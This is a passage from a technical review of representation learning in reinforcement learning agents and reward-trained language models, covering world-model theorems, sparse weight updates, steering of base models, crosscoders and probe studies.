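where the matrix M determines which differences between inputs the kernel φ_M takes into account. The method fits the α_i, computes G for the fitted predictor, uses it to update M, and repeats, without any backpropagation. According to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), these machines achieved state-of-the-art results on benchmarks of tabular data and closed the gap to neural networks on certain vision tasks. In 2023 Beaglehole and colleagues extended the method to many layers by alternating G with untrained random features, as *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes.

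So G is enough to produce useful features, at least on some tasks. These tests used supervised targets, and they don't prove that gradient descent works by the same rule.

### From labels to rewards

In the simplest case, the supervised results also hold for learning from reward. Suppose an agent sees the d bits, guesses y, and gets a reward if it is right. As with the digit images earlier, its average update is the supervised update multiplied by the probability of a right guess. At first that probability is ½ for every input, so the hidden layer learns the same two bits at about half the speed. With 1,000 possible answers, the probability would start at 1/1,000.

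Agents that bootstrap have another difficulty, because their targets depend on the features they are still learning. Temporal-difference learning, for example, moves each state's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The classic proof that it converges, published by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in 1997, avoids the difficulty by keeping the features fixed. The proof holds for a fixed policy when the estimated value is a linear function of the features and the states come from the policy's own behaviour. The final error is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that the features allow, or 100 times for γ = 0.99.

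A short calculation shows how bootstrapping changes the signal that reaches the features. Let V be the list of estimated values, V^π the true values under the policy, and P the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another. The average errors that drive learning are then

δ = (I − γP)(V^π − V),

whereas training on actual returns would give V^π − V. Bootstrapping thus multiplies the part of the error along an eigenvector of P by 1 − γλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.02 for a pattern that hardly changes from one state to the next (λ = 0.99) and 1.98 for one that flips at almost every step (λ = −0.99). The features get a strong signal about how a state differs from its successor and a weak one about how whole regions of the environment differ.

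In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, temporal-difference learning reaches the best solution available to the network, and the network's features converge to those of that solution. In earlier proofs for wide networks, the features stayed near their random starting point. But the theorem assumes a fixed policy, a fixed distribution of states, and tiny steps. A DQN has several layers, changes its policy as it learns, and trains on old experience, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the loss of rank that Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues measured.

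### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Another line of theory starts from an agent's competence, however the agent acquired it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, in which an agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P_ss′(a). A world model is a set of estimates P̂_ss′(a) of these probabilities. This is a stronger kind of model than the board representation in Othello-GPT, which represents a state but not what happens next.

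A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each to be reached now, at the next step or eventually, and it may offer a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent sees the full state, takes the goal as an input, and never acts at random. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that such an agent's behaviour determines estimates with

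|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √( 2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best success rate (δ = 0.9), this limit rises to 0.22, but increasing n to 10,001 while keeping δ at 0.9 lowers it to 0.022. For a rare transition with probability 0.001, the limit at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is nearly 0.005, about five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

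The proof recovers the agent's model from its choices between goals. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it. The robot must choose between two goals for its next ten pushes, "the door opens at most r times" and "it opens more than r times", and its first action commits it to one of them. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more" up to r = 6 and "at most" from r = 7. An observer who sees it switch there can infer that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, without watching any pushes. Goals that cover more pushes narrow this range, while an imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, which widens it.

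Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the depth at which the agent kept its average failure rate low.

### Agents that consider only the next step

The theorem does not hold for an agent whose goals all concern the next state. If pushing opens the door with probability 0.9 and pulling with 0.6, the agent should push, but it should also push if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can narrow down an individual transition probability from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is optimal.

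Most game-playing agents do look further ahead, but they pursue one reward rather than many goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with k states and m actions, about which nothing is known at first. They show that learning which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal for any one non-constant reward over states provides exactly k log₂ m bits about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment would take 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore perform one task perfectly while containing only a small part of a world model.

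### Objections and extensions

Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals in the theorem feel unnatural. Few people would ask a robot to open a door at most seven times in ten pushes. The proof needs only about n such goals for each transition, but an agent trained on ordinary tasks might still fail on them.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether any realistic agent is general enough. They proved that, for any δ below 1, a deterministic agent that ignores its history and isn't optimal will miss the required success rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This makes the theorem's assumption look demanding when the maximum depth n is large, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which fixes n and allows agents with memory. They also showed that where an agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false model under which the same behaviour looks competent.

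Their alternative gives guarantees for single transitions on which the agent passes a set of tests. For δ below ½, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

where P is the true probability. In one comparison at n = 100, this gave a limit of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from the original theorem. However, the procedure needs the true probability in order to certify a transition, so it can check an agent's knowledge but not replace missing knowledge of the environment. The agents in their experiments also planned with an explicit model, so it is no surprise that one could be recovered.

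*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent never act at random and proves a similar bound for δ below ½. Some such limit is necessary, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets wins half the time without knowing anything about the door, and that is at least half the best possible rate.

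### From behaviour to hidden layers

The theorem is about the whole policy, the function from histories and goals to actions. Richens and colleagues point out that the policy is computed from the activations, so the information must be somewhere in the network. They don't claim that the agent uses it to plan.

It also doesn't have to be in a form that a probe could read. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, even though no entry contains a transition probability. Li and colleagues give a similar example, a lookup table that perfectly predicts boards in tic-tac-toe, to argue that perfect behaviour doesn't require a world model in their sense. In the door example, an observer can find the probability only by comparing the robot's answers to several bets. For any one bet, the activations need to encode only which side to take, so a probe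 could fail even though the theorem holds.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets closer to a claim about internal states by studying agents that see only part of their environment. Different hidden dynamics can then produce identical observations, so good performance no longer guarantees that an observer can recover the transition probabilities. But when two histories look the same at the current moment and call for opposite bets about the future, an agent that does well on average across such bets must still keep most of these histories apart in its memory. The guarantee is strongest where the odds are far from even. This fits the Capture the Flag agents, which had to remember events they could no longer see. The result guarantees that the two histories produce different activations, but not that a linear probe could find the difference, and it doesn't apply to distinctions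 that the agent's tasks never test.

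## Language models trained further by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far started from random weights, so anything their hidden layers encoded came from the architecture or from their own training. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict an enormous amount of text before it receives any reward. Developers might then give it mathematics problems, let it write out its reasoning, and reward the answers that end with the right number. If a probe finds a useful feature in the finished model, the model may have learned that feature before reinforcement learning began.

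If a model starts checking its arithmetic after reinforcement learning, it may have learned new features for checking or connected existing features in a new way. It may also have already learned to check from textbooks and now do so more often. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare the model with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning. They often also compare it with a copy that went through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples.

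### Small changes to the weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training and counted the weights that stayed the same to within 0.00001. After reinforcement learning, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards without worked examples, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

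The weights that did change were spread across nearly every weight matrix. The researchers then repeated the training of two models, updating only those weights. The retrained models matched the originals to within 0.0001 in every weight and had slightly better average scores.

Reward training seems to adjust the whole network rather than a small subnetwork, but many of the adjustments are too small to be recorded in bfloat16, the number format these models use to store their weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that when the models used a more precise format, they performed just as well and the updates were no longer sparse. Bfloat16 has only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, its neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than about 0.00006 is lost to rounding. This would also explain why freezing the "unchanged" weights did no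 harm. The fine-tuned models in the comparison used bfloat16 too, so it still shows that reward training moves the weights less than fine-tuning does.

The share of weights that training leaves unchanged seems to depend mostly on whether the training text resembles what the model would have written anyway, and may not depend on the reward itself. Ordinary supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning, although it learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance. When the text was unlike the model's own, DPO left only about 7% unchanged.

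### Staying close to the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. As the reward-trained models improved on the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The models trained by supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task, but their benchmark scores fell much more. The researchers found the same difference in a robot policy.

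The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the base model's. If π₀ is the base model and π the trained one, the measure is the KL divergence

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

averaged over the new task's inputs x. It explained 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small network that classified digits as odd or even.

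A simple case shows why reward training stays close. Suppose the base model gives one correct answer a probability of 30%, another correct answer 10%, and wrong answers 60%. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 75% and 25%. Of all the ways to be always right, this one is closest to the base model, at a divergence of 1.3 bits. If the worked examples happen to use only the second answer, they pull its probability towards 100%, which is 3.3 bits away. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, policy gradients converge to the closest solution. (The theorem and these figures use the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the digit experiment.)

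Supervised training can also keep a model close to the base model if its examples are chosen to do so. In the digit experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the base model's own answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

The researchers also compared the models' hidden layers on paragraphs from Wikipedia, with a measure like the one Lindsay and colleagues used, where 1 means that two models represent the same paragraphs as similar to each other. Reward-trained models scored 0.94 against the base model, while fine-tuned models with about the same accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. Reward training left the model's general representation of text mostly intact. Because the paragraphs were unrelated to the new task, this doesn't rule out new features that are active only on that task.

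### Steering a base model into reasoning

If a base model already has the features that reasoning needs, activating those features should make it reason. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a model trained from it to reason at length before answering. The 2026 version covers nine pairs. Four of the reasoning models learned from reward (the Open-Reasoner-Zero, or ORZ, models), four learned from worked examples written by DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B learned first from examples and then from reward.

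The method has three steps:

1. Average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it writes, and fit a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features. Each feature stands for a kind of reasoning step.
2. Run the base model on the reasoning model's text and find the places where the two predict different next words. For each kind of step, learn a vector that makes the base model predict the reasoning model's word when added to its activations.
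3. Let the base model write an answer. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next word, use the reasoning model's activations to pick the kind of step, and add the matching vector to the base model.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The last column is the steered model's gain as a share of the reasoning model's gain.

| Reasoning model | Learned from | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
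|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reward | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reward | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reward | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reward | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Examples | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Examples | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Examples | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Examples | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
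| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the reward-trained models across three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 8.5% for the four models trained on examples, or 11% if QwQ-32B is included. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that training on reward mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while training on worked examples teaches it new ones.

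The 32B models are the best test of this, because all three have the same base model and nearly the same final score. The 1.5B models are less comparable, because they have different base models and very different final scores (93.4% for R1-Distill-1.5B and 58.6% for ORZ-1.5B).

The learned vectors matter. In tests on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, random vectors of the same length made the base model worse. Choosing among the learned vectors at random closed 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method.

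The base model's own contribution is harder to measure, because the reasoning model reads along and marks every place where it would have written something else. That help alone makes a large difference. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which the base model writes the text, but the reward-trained model supplies the word wherever the two models' top choices differ, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from reward training without changing the base model's activations. Making the model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Venhoff's vectors give the base model less help, because each can only suggest a kind of step and the base model must fill in the content. Still, the reward-trained model may need features of its own to recognise when a step is due, and Venhoff's experiment doesn't test whether the base model has those features.

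Steering also closed less of the gap in larger models, which the average of 76% doesn't show. For the two larger reward-trained models, it closed 50% to 60% of the gap on MATH500. The remaining gap could be due to something that reward training added, or to something that a dozen vectors can't express. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for the example-trained models are ambiguous in the same way.

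### One dictionary for two models

A more direct way to look for new features is to list the features of both models and compare the lists. Separately trained sparse autoencoders are unsuitable because feature 500 in one has no relation to feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder solves this by fitting one dictionary to both models. If h and h′ are the activations before and after training for the same text, it finds feature activations f_j such that, apart from constants,

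h ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j and h′ ≈ Σ_j f_j d′_j.

Each feature has the same activation in both models but a separate direction in each, d_j and d′_j. If d_j is zero and d′_j isn't, the feature appears to be new.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this appearance can be false. The original crosscoder adds a penalty proportional to Σ_j f_j(‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖) to keep the number of active features low, and this penalty causes two errors.

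One problem is shrinkage: the crosscoder's penalty on length makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature with activation 1 and true strength s in one of the models, the crosscoder sets the length d to minimise (s − d)² + βd. This gives d = s − β/2, or zero if s is less than β/2. With β = 0.4, a feature of strength 0.15 before training and 1 after it gets lengths of 0 and 0.8. The feature existed before training and grew stronger, but it looks new in the crosscoder.

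The crosscoder can also split a shared feature in two. The penalty is f(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) for one feature with both directions, and a total of f‖d‖ + f‖d′‖ for two features with one direction each. These are equal, so the penalty does not favor keeping the feature whole, and the crosscoder may list the same concept once as lost and once as new.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original method listed 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but many of these also helped explain the base model's activations. Replacing the method's penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features largely solved the problem. Some features still appeared only in the chat version, including ones for false information and for refusing requests. Chat training usually combines training on examples with training on reward, so we can't attribute these features to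 reward alone. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning.

### What appeared to be new after reward training

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, once with reinforcement learning and once on worked examples. Training on worked examples badly damaged some other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common sense fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after training on worked examples, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

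Crosscoders found many features that were almost unique to the example-trained models, but very few that were unique to the reward-trained ones. These crosscoders used the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, whose errors make old features look new. Those errors may have inflated the count for the example-trained models, but they can't easily explain the low count for the reward-trained ones.

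Shi and colleagues then took questions that the base model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the reward-trained model. They found 50 such features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting them to zero made the reward-trained models fail 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the test. Amplifying them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers.

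The researchers infer that the base models had the necessary knowledge but weren't using it. That may be right, but the choice of questions makes both results look stronger than they are. Any disturbance could only lower the score of a model that got every question right, or raise the score of one that got every question wrong. Most of the tests offer four or five answers, so random guessing would correct 20% to 25% of the wrong answers. The 56% on science questions is well above that, but several other figures aren't.

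Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, examined a version of Qwen2.5-3B that had learned from reward to call software tools. On 40 test prompts, amplifying a single feature raised the rate at which the model chose a correct tool by 65 percentage points. The feature responds to the markers that format a tool call. Their crosscoder reserves a fixed share of its features for the reward-trained model, so finding a feature in that share isn't evidence that the base model lacked it. They don't claim that the base model was unable to use tools, and they didn't look for the prompt that would best bring out that ability.

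Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, fitted one sparse autoencoder to the pooled activations of a small Qwen model and its checkpoints from reinforcement learning. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps. Features for the objects and units in the problem grew weaker.

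They marked each answer twice, once strictly, requiring both the right number and the format rewarded in training, and once for the number alone. The table gives the results of adding the strengthened features to the base model.

| Model | Correct and in the right format | In the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Base with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| Reward-trained | 17.5% | 53.3% |

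Accuracy changed much less when the format was ignored. In this short training run, the model mostly learned from the reward to present answers in a form the automatic marker could read. Readers of a study that reports only strict scores could easily mistake this for better reasoning.

In robot policies built on vision-language models, reward training also seems to use directions that were already informative. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how reward training changed each of the vectors that such a policy adds to its hidden state. Activations along the directions of these changes predicted whether an attempt would succeed, both before and after reward training.

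### Probes during reward training

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted mistakes in solutions to school mathematics problems and trained probes to detect them at 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. The probes showed no clear improvement across checkpoints, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84, where guessing gives 0.5. But the model's own accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement for the hidden layers to reflect.

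*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports the opposite for models that play simple games, including Sokoban, from images. Over 11 checkpoints, probes for the game state became more accurate in the language layers, mostly early in training, but did not improve in the visual encoder, which processes the image.

This is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning changes what a probe can decode from a language model. But since probe results for the encoder did not improve and later layers can't add information about the image, the training probably made existing information easier to decode. The two studies' results may differ because language models' training data contains far more school mathematics than pictures of Sokoban boards.

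Probe accuracy can rise clearly even when a model isn't trained on rewards. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a language model only on examples of valid plans for puzzles such as stacking blocks. Linear probes could then decode whether an action was allowed and some facts about the state. Training on random sequences of moves that covered many states generally worked better than training on optimal plans. In *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026), probes could tell successful steps from failing ones in agents doing household tasks and science experiments. The researchers used rewards to label the steps, but the agents had learned from demonstrations.

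### Whether reward can add abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reward training can teach a language model to solve problems that its base model can't. Du and colleagues cite work on both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reward training only makes the model favour solutions the base model could already produce, while Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged training expands what the model can solve. In nearly all of this work, researchers grade the model's answers without examining its hidden layers.

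The usual test gives both models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in k = 256 independent attempts. Raising p to 0.5 makes the model fifty times as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but raises its chance of success within 256 attempts only from 92% to almost 100%. A model trained by reinforcement learning can therefore be far ahead of the original model on the first attempt and lose its lead when both get many attempts.

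The test has no natural cut-off, however, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and so, strictly speaking, can always produce a solution. With p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only 2.5%, so the problem will probably count as beyond the base model. If training then raises p to 0.5, researchers can disagree about whether the model has gained a new ability or could already solve the problem.

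Bangera and Gupta's model solved 94.5% of problems at least once in 256 attempts before reinforcement learning and 96.9% after it. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge it needed. That is probably true for most of the problems, but the test can't show whether the model learned something new to solve the additional 2.4%.

Du and colleagues took 29 problems for which their base model's most likely answer was wrong and the reward-trained model was right. The base model solved every one within 64 attempts. But it already solved them on about one attempt in four, so they were a poor test of whether the training had added a new ability.

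Long training may matter because a model must get better at easier problems before it can occasionally solve harder ones and learn from them directly. In GRPO, a common method, an answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same problem. If every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Du's team continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning, beyond the earlier improvement in format. They also found a small set of arithmetic features that the model needed, since removing them greatly reduced its accuracy while removing random features did not. Adding these features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain. Reward training may have changed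 how the network uses the features over many steps, which adding a fixed vector can't reproduce. The base model could equally lack something else that the features depend on.
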